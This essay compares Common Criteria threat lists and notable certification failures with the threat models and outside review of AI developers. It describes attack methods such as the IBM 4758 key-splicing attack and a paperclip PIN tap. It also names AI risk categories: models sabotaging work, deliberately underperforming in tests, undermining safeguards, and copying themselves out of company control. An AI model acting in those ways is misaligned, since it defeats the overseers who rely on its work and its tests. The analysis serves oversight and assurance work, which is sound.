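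The informal questions that certification bodies and evaluators ask may matter more than any of these rules, but there is little public record of them. In France, for example, the laboratory's report is confidential. Anderson wrote in 2020 that industry people considered German evaluations almost impossibly difficult and Dutch ones moderate, while Spain and Hungary let their laboratories go easy on sponsors. A German evaluation might cost three times as much as a Hungarian one. He added that nobody inside the system could say this publicly without causing a diplomatic incident.

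If he was right, a strict certification body mostly affects vendors who choose it. Vendors could shop around for laboratories as well as countries. Anderson traces this to ITSEC, the European criteria of 1991, under which the vendor rather than the government arranged the evaluation. A laboratory that cut corners could in theory lose its licence, but Anderson says none ever did.

### Guidance on deriving threats

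Part 1 of the Common Criteria refers authors to ISO/IEC 15446, a guide to writing profiles and Security Targets. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, publishes a more specific method called threat, vulnerability and risk analysis. The analyst makes an inventory of assets, looks systematically for weaknesses and for threats that could exploit them, estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat, and then chooses countermeasures. The kinds of threat to consider include denial of service. Someone who applied this method carefully to the door controller would ask what happens when commands cannot get through, and would probably identify flooding as a threat.

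A method of this kind also records which threats the analyst considered, which were rejected, and why. This record is much easier to review than a bare list, because the reviewer can disagree with a stated reason instead of having to imagine what is missing.

But nobody has to carry out that review. The evaluator applies the same work units whether a vendor spent a month on a risk analysis or wrote the list in an afternoon. Even if the vendor's records showed that its analysts had found the flooding threat and a manager had deleted it, no work unit would allow the evaluator to fail the list for that omission.

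ANSSI may be in a better position. Article 3 of the decree requires the sponsor to give ANSSI, on request, everything it needs for its work. That seems broad enough to include a risk analysis, at least where ANSSI wants one to decide whether the objectives are relevant. However, the French government did not make a risk analysis a compulsory part of the sponsor's file.

### What the standard leaves to the buyer

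The standard directly tells only buyers to compare the threat list with reality. According to clause 13.7.3.2 of Part 1, they should carefully check that the security problem in the Security Target matches their own, that their operating environment meets the objectives set for it, and that they follow the vendor's guidance when installing and running the product. If any of these conditions fails, they cannot rely on the assurance.

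There is a good argument for having buyers judge the threat list, since they are independent of the vendor, bear the loss, and know the building. A hospital's security manager knows whether patients would leave through a particular door in a fire, and whether the controller will sit in a locked cabinet or hang on a corridor wall. Neither the evaluator nor the profile's author can know this about each customer.

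However, according to the Common Criteria, many owners of assets lack the knowledge, expertise or resources to judge whether security controls are sufficient and correct, and can order an evaluation for that reason. Judging the threat list may be the hardest part of judging sufficiency. An annex lists questions that a Security Target can answer for a potential customer, and marks "Does the TOE address my security problem" as one for experts. The hospital's manager can see that the document mentions forged commands and altered logs, but would have to think of flooding unprompted to notice that it is missing.

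The annex describes an easier check for buyers whose government or organization has already defined its needs in a profile. They can look up whether the vendor claims conformance to it. A small clinic can then benefit from the work of a national health service, for example, as long as the two have similar points of entry and face similar attackers.

A buyer who finds a gap can sometimes fill it. If the vendor assumes that employees are honest, the building's operator can write penalties for tampering into employees' contracts, a measure close to one of the standard's own examples. If the vendor assumes that only certain traffic reaches the controller, the operator can install a firewall that somebody else has evaluated. But the operator can do this only for assumptions and omissions it has noticed.

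The current text also bars a vendor from describing the product type in a way that leads customers to expect functions it lacks, such as calling a product a cash-machine card when it cannot identify or authenticate anyone. An evaluator could perhaps object on this ground if the vendor called the box a "fire-exit controller". The vendor could then call it a "door controller", or give the type as "none" if no readily available type fits, without changing the threat list.

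Buyers also have to watch for changes to the threat list. If someone finds a new vulnerability after certification, the vendor can correct the product, but Part 1 also allows the vendor to change the Security Target so that the vulnerability falls outside the evaluation. In either case, the old results may no longer be valid. If a researcher showed that an employee with a service cable can rewrite the controller's log, the vendor could remove T.LOG and have the same controller evaluated again. A customer who sees only the new certificate might assume the vendor had fixed the problem, and would have to compare the two threat lists to learn that the threat had been removed instead.

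Buyers are also limited in what they can read. Eurosmart argues that only sanitized versions of Security Targets should be public, which it considers consistent with the EUCC regulation and necessary to protect sensitive information. Vendors have legitimate secrets about how a chip works, but it is less clear why they would ever need to withhold the threats, policies and assumptions, since a buyer cannot make the comparison in clause 13.7.3.2 without them.

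Sometimes the law decides for the buyer whether a threat list is adequate. The EU's eIDAS regulation requires businesses to recognize digital signatures made with smartcards. Anderson objects that the card signs whatever the computer sends it, so a virus can obtain a valid signature on a document the user never saw. He says the protection profiles left this problem out because it was too hard to solve. A business that thinks the omission matters still has to accept the signature.

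Large buyers have at times run evaluations themselves. From 1985 to 2000, the US National Security Agency evaluated computer systems for government use under an earlier standard, the Orange Book. Taxpayers paid for the evaluations, and vendors could not choose the laboratory. But an evaluation could take two or three years, and Anderson writes that the evaluated products were always obsolete, which kept the market small and prices high.

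Insurers are a closer comparison for a door controller. In 1894 the American insurance industry set up a joint testing laboratory, now Underwriters' Laboratories, which began approving security products in 1913. Insurers pay for much of the damage from burglaries, so they have a reason to care about the attacks burglars actually use. However, such laboratories also earn much of their income from testing fees.

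Even so, the laboratories missed some attacks. In 2000, a laboratory might have required a high-security lock to resist picking for ten minutes without testing it against bumping, in which a burglar strikes a specially cut key to jolt the lock open. By 2010, better tools had made bumping a major threat. Insurers' laboratories in some countries, including Germany, have been willing to withdraw certificates as attacks improved. Those in the United States seem reluctant to do so, and Anderson suspects they fear being sued.

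## What broken certified products show

Attackers and researchers have broken both certified locks and certified IT products, but a break is evidence about a product's threat list only if the list was at fault. Suppose a thief gets through a door fitted with a certified controller. If the thief opened the casing and bridged two wires in a building without a cabinet, the vendor had excluded that attack by assuming the controller would be in one. If the thief forged an unlock command, the vendor had listed the threat as T.FORGE, and something went wrong later. Perhaps nobody reviewed the laboratory's work, or a competent laboratory missed a flaw in the authentication.

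The cases differ in whether an evaluator who knew about the attack beforehand could have failed the product. The evaluator could not have failed it over the bridged wires unless the stated threats or assumptions had been different. The forged command was already grounds for failure, so a longer threat list would have made no difference.

### Windows 2000 and its friendly users

Microsoft announced an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). Windows 2000 claimed conformance to the Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP), with some additions. CAPP is meant for an "assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needs protection against accidental or casual attempts to break in. It excludes determined attacks by hostile and well-funded attackers, and states that it does not fully address malicious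 developers or administrators. Another CAPP passage, which appears in TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005), allows a conforming product on a network only if the whole network operates under the same constraints and belongs to a single management domain, neither of which is true of the Internet.

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the operating-systems researcher Jonathan Shapiro turned these conditions into advice for buyers. They should not connect the computer to the Internet, use e-mail, or install software from a developer they did not completely trust. He thought the last condition probably ruled out even a word processor, since Microsoft had accidentally shipped CDs with viruses several times. He conceded that CAPP was the most complete standardized profile for operating systems at the time. He also criticized EAL4, comparing it to a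 financial audit that checks that all the paperwork is there but never checks the numbers. He wrote that evaluators inspected essentially none of the code.

In *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) replied that nobody had claimed CAPP was enough for a computer on the Internet. CAPP's requirements came from a class in the Orange Book of 1985. He agreed that an assurance level means nothing to buyers who have not compared the requirements with their own needs, but thought they should make that comparison themselves by reading the Security Target. He considered Shapiro wrong about EAL4. Evaluators at that level choose part of the code to examine and continue sampling if what they find worries them. They also confirm some of the developer's test results and run their own tests.

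Jarvis has the stronger argument about EAL4 because he quotes the methodology's instructions. The complaint persisted anyway, and in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) a critic named Paller said, "You are testing the paperwork." Both sides accept that the profile, CAPP, was inadequate for a computer on the Internet, and neither suggests that the evaluators should have rejected it for that reason.

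Windows 2000 resembles the version of the door controller whose vendor assumes honest employees. CAPP stated the exclusion openly, and a careful buyer could find it, but the assumption was mostly unrealistic for a general-purpose operating system in 2002. The evaluators did not necessarily overlook this. Some government offices ran closed networks with vetted staff, and for them the assumption may have been reasonable.

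Despite three years of public criticism of the assumption, Microsoft used CAPP again when it obtained certificates for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 in December 2005. In the comments under Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Windows Receives EAL 4+ Certification* (2005), Ray Potter, who had run a vendor's certification programme, defended this choice. He said that Microsoft was meeting the demands of its many government customers who required conformance to CAPP. He also thought it very likely that users were not running the evaluated configuration. If he was right, buyers had set the threat list through procurement policy and then used the product in a configuration that had not been evaluated.

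Another reader in the same discussion reported that the evaluators' technical report ended with their concerns about how the vendor had written the Security Target and what the evaluation covered. One pseudonymous comment is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the work units, under which evaluators can raise such concerns without having grounds to fail the product.

CAPP's wording probably misled some buyers too. It described the intended environment as having "a moderate level of risk to the assets". In a mailing-list message, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, Shapiro (2002) called the word "moderate" very unfortunate and saw it as a form of "grade inflation" by people who feared that assurance would otherwise look impossibly difficult. In a second message that day, he recalled that CAPP's authors had named EAL3 as the highest level its functional requirements could support. He could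 not see how anyone had properly issued an EAL4 result, but allowed that Microsoft's additions, which he had not examined, might explain it.

### Gaps that a knowledgeable reader could find

Ross Anderson's *Assurance and Sustainability* describes a clearer example of an incomplete threat list than CAPP, where a buyer could at least read which attackers were excluded by assumption. A 1999 profile for automatic cash dispensers, by Anderson's account, missed many problems that were already well known. Its writers had also "elected not to include any security policy".

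The rule at the time on "known or presumed threats" did not prevent omissions, because authors could leave out any problem they did not require protection against. However, Anderson gives this profile only one sentence, and he does not name the missing problems or any dispenser that thieves robbed because of them.

The evaluation of a signature card leaves out the computer that displays the document, even though the card signs whatever that computer sends it. Later profiles covered remote signing services, in which a server holds the user's key. Evaluators examine the tamper-resistant hardware that stores the key and the software that sends it documents to sign. According to Anderson, the service provider's front-end software gets only an audit, and the app on the user's phone may or may not have some protection against malware. Evaluators now examine more components than they did for signature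 cards, but still not the one that displays the document to the signer.

Anderson needed only some knowledge of how fraud works to see both gaps, not an exhaustive search. These examples suggest that a short search by someone with that knowledge would have found many missing threats, although the standard's drafters had reason to worry that such a search has no natural end.

A similar gap led to a practical attack on the IBM 4758, a security module in which banks kept cryptographic keys. According to *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012), the module held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a separate American standard, after a stringent evaluation of its tamper resistance. The evaluators did not examine the IBM software that controlled how banks used the keys.

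That software handled strong 112-bit keys and, for compatibility with older systems, weak 56-bit ones. It refused to export a strong key encrypted under a weak one, because an attacker could find a weak key by trying every possibility. But it stored a weak key as a pair of identical halves and did not bind the halves together. An attacker could have the module generate two weak keys, find both by brute force (two days' work in 2001), and join half of one to half of the other. The module treated the result as a strong key and exported the bank's other keys under it, so the attacker, who knew its value, could decrypt them. The tamper-detecting mesh and X-ray sensors did not help, because the attack used only the software interface. Anderson adds that some of the modules vulnerable to attacks through their software interfaces did have Common Criteria certificates.

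### A listed threat and a paperclip

PIN entry devices, the terminals on which shoppers type their PINs, failed for a different reason. The Common Criteria profile for these terminals covers the "addition of any PIN tapping device". A terminal must either detect such an attack with high probability or respond automatically so that its security policy still holds.

Murdoch and colleagues describe how easily criminals could tap the Ingenico i3300. It had a compartment at the back with room for a tapping device. A criminal only had to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a line that carried PINs and card details without encryption. Criminals were already attacking this model in similar ways before researchers published the attack in 2008.

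Sellers advertised the terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. The researchers could not find out which laboratory had evaluated it and were refused the certification report, although both should be public. A licensed laboratory had done an evaluation, but no certification body had taken part. APACS, the trade body for British banks, ran its own scheme and called such terminals "Common Criteria evaluated" instead of "certified". According to Anderson, GCHQ, the agency responsible for the Common Criteria in Britain, considered this not its problem because nobody had registered the evaluation with it and nobody claimed the terminals were certified. But Murdoch and colleagues point out that APACS's wording did not stop vendors from claiming that they were.

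In *SoK*, a survey of how evaluations go wrong, former evaluator Patel (2026) calls this terminal certified and attributes its failure to the limits of vulnerability analysis, saying nobody had thought of such a cheap attack. "Certified" seems to be a mistake, given what Murdoch and colleagues found. The explanation may be right, but outsiders cannot check it without the laboratory's report. The evaluators may never have thought of using a paperclip, may have thought of it but overestimated the difficulty, or may have reported it to a client who had no certification body to satisfy.

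Under any of these explanations, a longer threat list would not have helped, because an evaluator who knew about the paperclip already had a requirement to cite. A certification body might not have caught the flaw either, since certification bodies approved the Infineon chips in which researchers later found ROCA and EUCLEAK.

### Two flaws that evaluators missed in Infineon's chips

Infineon's secure chips go into identity cards, login devices and computers. In October 2017 researchers announced ROCA, a flaw in how Infineon's software library generated keys for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA public key is the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who can factor it can forge the owner's signature. The library generated primes with a recognizable structure, which made factoring much easier. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) reports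 that, on one processor core, factoring takes under three months for a 1024-bit key and under 100 years for a 2048-bit key. A thousand cores would therefore factor the longer key in about five weeks.

The ROCA flaw had been present since at least 2012 in devices certified at EAL5+, according to *ROCA*, a page from CRoCS, the Masaryk University research group that helped discover the flaw.

Not everyone blamed the evaluators. *ROCA Blaming Infineon Is the Easy Way Out*, a 2017 commentary from the security company RSA, argues that a certificate covers only what the Target of Evaluation names and excludes even closely related items. On that view, ROCA would be another problem with the boundary, like the signature cards.

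This defence is hard to reconcile with the certificates. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, traced ROCA through certification documents and found two Infineon chip certificates that name the affected version of the RSA library. ROCA was most likely within scope, because the fault lay in how Infineon chose primes rather than in RSA itself, and evaluators are supposed to check that a vendor has implemented an algorithm correctly. The point is arguable, and a better defence might be that the standard excludes weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from vulnerability analysis, since CRoCS calls ROCA an algorithmic vulnerability.

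It is hard to say how many evaluations missed the flaw. Janovsky and colleagues matched 16 certified smartcards to it directly and found more than 100 certificates that refer to the two chip certificates. Neither figure is a count of evaluations that should have failed, because a product built on the chip may never use it to generate RSA keys. Estonia's identity card did have the flaw but is not counted in the second figure, because it used a different certified chip with the same library.

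EUCLEAK is a clearer case. In 2024 NinjaLab, a security research company, showed that someone with physical access to a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts, could extract its secret key and clone the device. One step in the signature calculation, a modular inversion, took longer for some secret values than for others, and an attacker could measure the difference in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. NinjaLab worked out Infineon's implementation on the Feitian A22, a more open card with a similar chip, before attacking the YubiKey. It then found the same flaw in more recent Infineon chips. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a project at the security firm NCC Group to reproduce the attack.

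The flaw had gone unnoticed through about 80 evaluations between 2010 and 2024, according to NinjaLab's paper, as quoted by a reader of Schneier on Security (2024). The evaluations were at AVA_VAN.4 for the chips that protect computers and at AVA_VAN.5, the highest level, for the others. The affected certificates also went through just under 30 rounds of maintenance in that time.

An evaluator who had found this flaw could have acted on it. Monitoring the signals that a product leaks is one of the general kinds of attack that evaluators must consider, and smartcard laboratories share a catalogue of such methods. Later events also suggest that the attack was within scope. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products that Germany's BSI had certified apparently needed a new certification because they met the security criteria only with updated software. The existing criteria were therefore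 enough to require the vendor to correct the product.

The eighty evaluations probably gave far fewer than eighty independent chances to find the flaw, because the evaluation of a card often relies on an existing certificate for its chip. Only some of the laboratories may have studied the inversion closely. Patel also points out that the methodology has no work unit for finding an unknown flaw. Evaluators search, form hypotheses and test them, and how far they get depends on their skill, curiosity and remaining time.

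Even a perfect threat list would not have protected the owners of these devices. The two flaws also suggest that failing to find a missing threat is weak evidence that the list is complete. These evaluators had the product, a declared requirement to test and a catalogue of known methods, and they still missed a flaw for 14 years. Someone looking for threats that nobody has written down has less information to work with.

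### Turning the standard into an argument

The failure of any single product may just be bad luck, so studies of the method are also useful. In *Using Argumentation to Evaluate Software Assurance Standards*, Graydon and Kelly (2013) rewrote version 3.1 of the Common Criteria as one explicit argument. Its top claim is the one users want a certificate to support, that the product "correctly implements countermeasures sufficient to minimise risk to assets". Below that are the standard's objectives, then its requirements, then the evidence each requirement calls for.

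Graydon then searched this argument for vague terms, hidden assumptions, fallacies and missing evidence. He found 173 issues and discarded 52 after checking them against the standard. Missing or inadequate evidence accounted for 60 of the remaining 121, and misleading or inadequate explanations for 28. The other 33 were mostly about vague wording.

The claim at the top is much stronger than the standard's own conclusion, which concerns only the security problem "as defined". Graydon and Kelly print 15 issues that they consider among the most serious. Only one concerns the security problem definition, and it is about clarity rather than missing threats, even though a product cannot minimize the risk to assets if its vendor overlooked a serious threat. The standard aims for a clearly defined problem but only requires the evaluator to confirm that certain elements are present. Graydon and Kelly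 deliberately left out the evaluation methodology, which partly closes this gap, since evaluators now examine whether policies and assumptions are clear enough to use.

The vendor's explanation for choosing particular assurance requirements does not have to be convincing. Graydon and Kelly also object that evaluating a document that contains one creates the false impression that somebody has judged the requirements appropriate. A threat list in an evaluated Security Target can create the same impression.

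This does not show that the standard deals well with missing threats. Graydon and Kelly do not print the other 106 issues, and some of them may concern threat identification. Graydon was also not a security specialist, so he could not systematically check whether bad experience with similar systems counted against the argument. That was the step of the method most likely to reveal a missing threat.

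Graydon and Kelly also suspect that the drafters did not require a judgement on clarity because reviewers might disagree. They reply that "imperfect evidence is more convincing than no evidence", and the same reply applies to judging whether a threat list is complete. Two laboratories might disagree over whether flooding belongs on the door controller's list, but a buyer would still learn more from their conflicting judgements than if neither had made one.

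Patel describes how the scope of an evaluation shrinks. For example, a vendor can declare that a company's user directory handles logins, which turns a function that evaluators would have tested into an assumption. Each step may be reasonable, but after enough of them there is little left to evaluate. Patel blames marketing pressure in some cases and, in others, consultants who look for the smallest claim that a laboratory can evaluate. Patel draws on published documents and on work at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021, and makes no claim about how common the practice is.

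### Five thousand certificates

Janovsky and colleagues collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates and wrote software to match the products to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. The software found at least one known vulnerability for each of 88 active and 274 archived certificates, or about 7 percent overall.

The true share is probably higher, because the software could match only 684 certificates to any product in the database. More than half of those 684 had a vulnerability, but that figure is likely too high for certified products in general, since products are often added to the database because someone found a flaw in them. Smartcards rarely appear there because their makers mostly report flaws through other channels. The researchers found only two distinct smartcard flaws, one of them ROCA, and excluded smartcards from the rest of the analysis.

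About 41 percent of the vulnerabilities were public before the product's certification date. Even the lowest level of vulnerability analysis includes a search of public sources, so the laboratories may have missed some of these. But some may not have affected the certified product, because the software treats a flaw in version 5.1 of a product as probably present in version 5.1.2, where the vendor may have fixed it.

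The most common weaknesses were buffer overflows, poor checking of input and exposure of sensitive information, much as in open-source software. These are mostly programming mistakes. The database records what kind of mistake caused a flaw but not whether the vendor's threat list covered the attack, so it is impossible to tell from these figures whether the list was incomplete or the evaluators missed the flaw.

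The researchers also tested whether stricter assurance requirements go with fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, which would be −1 if a higher level always went with a lower number and 0 if the two were unrelated:

| Requirement | Correlation with the number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with their average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall assurance level (EAL) | −0.02* | −0.28 |
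| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Security objectives (ASE_OBJ) | −0.07 | −0.14* |
| Security requirements (ASE_REQ) | −0.07 | −0.12* |

An asterisk marks a result that missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance.

Products that underwent deeper vulnerability analysis tend to have noticeably less severe flaws, but hardly fewer. For the two families under which evaluators check the links within the Security Target, the correlation with severity is so weak that it could be due to chance. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for the threat list, because its family, ASE_SPD, has only one component, so there are no levels to compare. None of these correlations proves a cause, since vendors who pay for a stricter evaluation may make different products or take more care anyway.

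In a smaller part of the study that bears more directly on threat lists, Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates to certificates whose products had acquired a known vulnerability since certification. In several, the vendor argued that the vulnerability was outside the Target of Evaluation and gave its reasons in an impact analysis that the public cannot read. In another, the vendor had changed the user guidance so that a vulnerable feature, switched off by default, would stay off. So vendors use the boundary to defend certificates in ordinary cases as well as famous ones, but outsiders cannot check whether the boundary was sensible.

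### Why the cases give no failure rate

Critics picked Windows 2000, the PIN terminal and Infineon's chips because something had gone wrong with them, so these examples cannot show what share of certified products have incomplete threat lists. To estimate that share, someone would have to pick certified products at random and compare each one's threat list with a list written by independent specialists for the same type of product.

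The published cases may also misrepresent which kind of failure is most common. Academic researchers like to attack secure chips, and a flaw that 80 evaluations missed makes news. When an attack falls outside the declared scope, the vendor can correctly reply that the certificate is still valid, and the attack may never be listed as a certification failure. Incomplete threat lists could therefore be more common than these cases suggest.

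There is no good comparison with uncertified products either. According to FCW's *GAO* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office criticized the American scheme for offering no metrics or evidence that the Common Criteria improves product security. Janovsky and colleagues compare the kinds of weakness in certified products with those in open-source projects, but not how often each group has them. None of these cases refutes Ray Potter's point, made in defence of Microsoft, that evaluation makes a vendor write detailed designs and test plans, which can improve a product even if its threat list is poor.

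Successes are even harder to count than failures, because when an evaluator or a certification body persuades a vendor to add a threat, the public sees only the longer list. Patel found a rare trace of such an exchange in the revision history of a published Security Target, where the vendor had written "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs" (observation reports). The certifier had evidently objected to what the vendor had left out, but the objection itself is not in the public record.

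## What reviewers of AI developers' threat models are asked to judge today

An AI developer's threat model serves much the same purpose as the threat list in a Security Target. The developer tests its AI model for the listed harms, protects against them, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Nobody has written an equivalent of the Common Criteria methodology for these documents, so reviewers have no numbered steps on which they must reach a verdict. What they judge depends mostly on the developer's published framework and the terms they agree on with the developer, though several recent laws add requirements.

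### How three developers choose their threats

Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has been in effect since July 8. It describes four capabilities that would call for stronger protections. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one covering known weapons and the other new ones. The third is an AI system that people rely on heavily and that could sabotage their work. The fourth is AI that automates or greatly speeds up research. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover at least the threat models behind these four capabilities.

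Anthropic must also state in each report how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess. A Common Criteria vendor never has to explain why one threat is on the list and another is not. Readers can use a developer's stated criteria to point out a missing threat that meets them, but the policy sets no standard for the criteria.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests its models for these and bases safeguards on the results. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

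Requiring threats to be measurable makes sense for a programme built on tests, since a company cannot tie a safeguard to a result it cannot obtain. But a harm can matter before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI deals with this partly through a second tier, called Research Categories, for which it is still developing threat models. In 2025 these were long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. A Security Target has no equivalent category for threats that the vendor takes seriously but cannot yet assess.

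In 2025 OpenAI also removed persuasion from its list of tracked harms, where it had been since the first version of the framework, a beta from December 2023. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules for model behaviour, its investigations of misuse and its limits on political campaigning. The beta had directly committed OpenAI to keep searching for "currently unknown categories of catastrophic risk". The Research Categories seem to be the nearest thing to that commitment in the current version.

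Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its third version of September 2025, starts from ways a model could cause severe harm and works back to the capability it would need. The three lists compare as follows:

| Harm | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Tracked | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Research only | Yes |
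| Cyberattacks | No | Tracked | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Tracked | Yes |
| AI that sabotages or escapes human control | Yes | Research only | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | No | Moved out in 2025 | Yes |

These companies sell similar general-purpose models, so differences in their customers are unlikely to explain the differences in their lists. Either the companies disagree about which harms are severe enough to include, or some of the lists are incomplete.

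Cyberattacks are the clearest case. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. The same month, Anthropic published a Risk Report that did not include cyberattacks among its core threat models. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that document, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) finds the exclusion odd. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own, but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice. He also notes that Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" partly because of recent cybersecurity incidents, although the report's structure does not address cyber directly.

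Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company disrupted over about eight months. The cases fall into seven areas, of which only biological misuse has its own threat model in the Risk Reports. The other six are hacking, covert influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, work on conventional weapons, and distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train another. The report gives reviewers a record of real attackers against which to test the company's judgement, which Common Criteria evaluators lack when they read a threat list. The six missing areas do not prove that the core list is incomplete, because the Risk Reports concern catastrophes and most fraud is not catastrophic.

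### One biological threat model, taken apart

Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is detailed enough to set out in Common Criteria terms:

| Element | What Anthropic declares |
|---|---|
| Agent | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| Asset | Human life, implied by a scale of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
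| Action | The team uses the model in place of a world-leading specialist to develop and deploy a new weapon |
| Assumptions | Scarce expertise is now the main barrier, and only a small number of people, perhaps hundreds, have it |

The threat is well formed, and Anthropic describes the attacker much more fully than a Common Criteria evaluator could demand. Anthropic also sets a fixed baseline by asking whether the team would have needed the specialist if the best AI models available were still those of 2023, so the answer does not change as people get used to stronger models.

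Under the Common Criteria, a vendor whose objectives do not counter a declared threat fails the evaluation. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes a gap between what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing "ASL-3" measures to a wider set of uses. Those measures include classifiers that block dangerous conversations, and Anthropic first adopted them as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. Its stricter recommendation for the industry is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model. Meeting it would probably take security close to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own.

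This arrangement gives less assurance that the developer has countered every listed threat, but it also weakens the incentive to shorten the list. The door controller's vendor deleted the threat to its log because keeping it meant either a six-month delay or a failed evaluation. Anthropic can keep a threat on its list and state that it has not fully countered it.

The assumptions are easier to dispute. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments put too much weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly cannot get from written instructions. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. If they are right, a model could add serious risk well before it can substitute for a world-leading specialist. The bomb case is weak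 evidence about *new* biological weapons, though, because making a known explosive is a different problem from making a pathogen nobody has made before. It is more directly relevant to Anthropic's other weapons threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training and known weapons.

Anthropic narrowed the threat in May 2026. The threshold used to be whether a model could "significantly help" such a team, and is now whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's stated reason, in its version history (Anthropic, 2026), is that the change better tracks "the threat model of concern". This reasoning has some merit, because a good search engine also helps and a threshold that every model crosses is useless. But a model that halved the time an existing team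 of specialists needs would help them a great deal without replacing anyone. thezvi accepts substitution as the primary scenario but worries about a company looking only at that one.

AI agents that run other software may open another route. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the AI developers' industry body, warns that agents may coordinate several specialized biological tools across a workflow, from planning to laboratory automation. Anthropic's wording covers this if the agent and its tools together replace the specialist. It is less clear whether it covers a case where most of the expertise is in tools built by other organizations and Claude only operates them. The network module soldered inside the door controller raised the same difficulty, because whether anyone examined it depended on where the product's boundary was drawn.

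The contractors' chats in The Next Web's headline concern a different assumption. Anthropic disclosed in August that its filters against biological weapons had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic had declared the filters as a protection, so a reader would naturally have assumed they applied to everyone outside the company. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have had to ask who could reach the model without passing through the filters. A longer list of weapons would not have revealed it.

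### What outside review the developers promise

Anthropic's own experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission. At least 200 employees receive the full text and can raise concerns.

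Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits too much for a reader to judge the conclusions, or if the Trust demands a review. The Trust has had that power since April 2026 but did not use it for the August report.

When a full review takes place, the reviewer must address whether the report contains enough information "to assess the identified risks", how strong the reasoning is, which key claims the reviewer disagrees with, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. The phrase "identified risks" resembles the Common Criteria's reference to the problem "as defined", because it refers to the risks the company has already named. The other topics are broad enough for a reviewer to object that a key conclusion fails because a threat is missing.

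The August report makes it easier to question whether the threat list is complete, because Anthropic explicitly claims in it that the list is good enough. Its argument about misaligned AI rests on eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model undermining safety research or copying itself out of the company's control, and Claim 7 of that argument is "Threat modeling is sufficient". A reviewer asked about "key claims" can dispute that one like any other, and thezvi does. He thinks the eight are a reasonable list of things that could go wrong, but that ruling them out does not rule out everything else. Since Anthropic prepared for exactly those eight, its success against them is poor evidence of how it would handle a threat it did not foresee.

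Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Anthropic says this review focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could pass a Risk Report for containing a section on how Anthropic selects threat models, even if the selection were poor.

The rules on who may review are stricter than those for Common Criteria laboratories, which the vendor chooses and pays. Neither the reviewing organization nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The organization should not depend entirely on work from AI developers, and the Trust must approve the choice. Some assessors also set their own rules. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI models, discloses its funding for each engagement, refuses funding that depends on the results, and states publicly when it had too little access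 to a model. Few Common Criteria certificates include comparable information about the laboratory.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, nobody outside the company has the job of asking whether a threat is missing from its list. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders. The group may seek an independent expert's opinion, and OpenAI may bring in outsiders to test a model's capabilities or try to break its safeguards when it thinks a release warrants this. These tests can show that OpenAI has underestimated a listed threat. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies likewise decide whether the company's protections are sufficient.

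In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, values the Risk Reports for their transparency but finds that they still rely largely on self-reporting. That description also fits all three companies' threat lists fairly well.

### What the laws require

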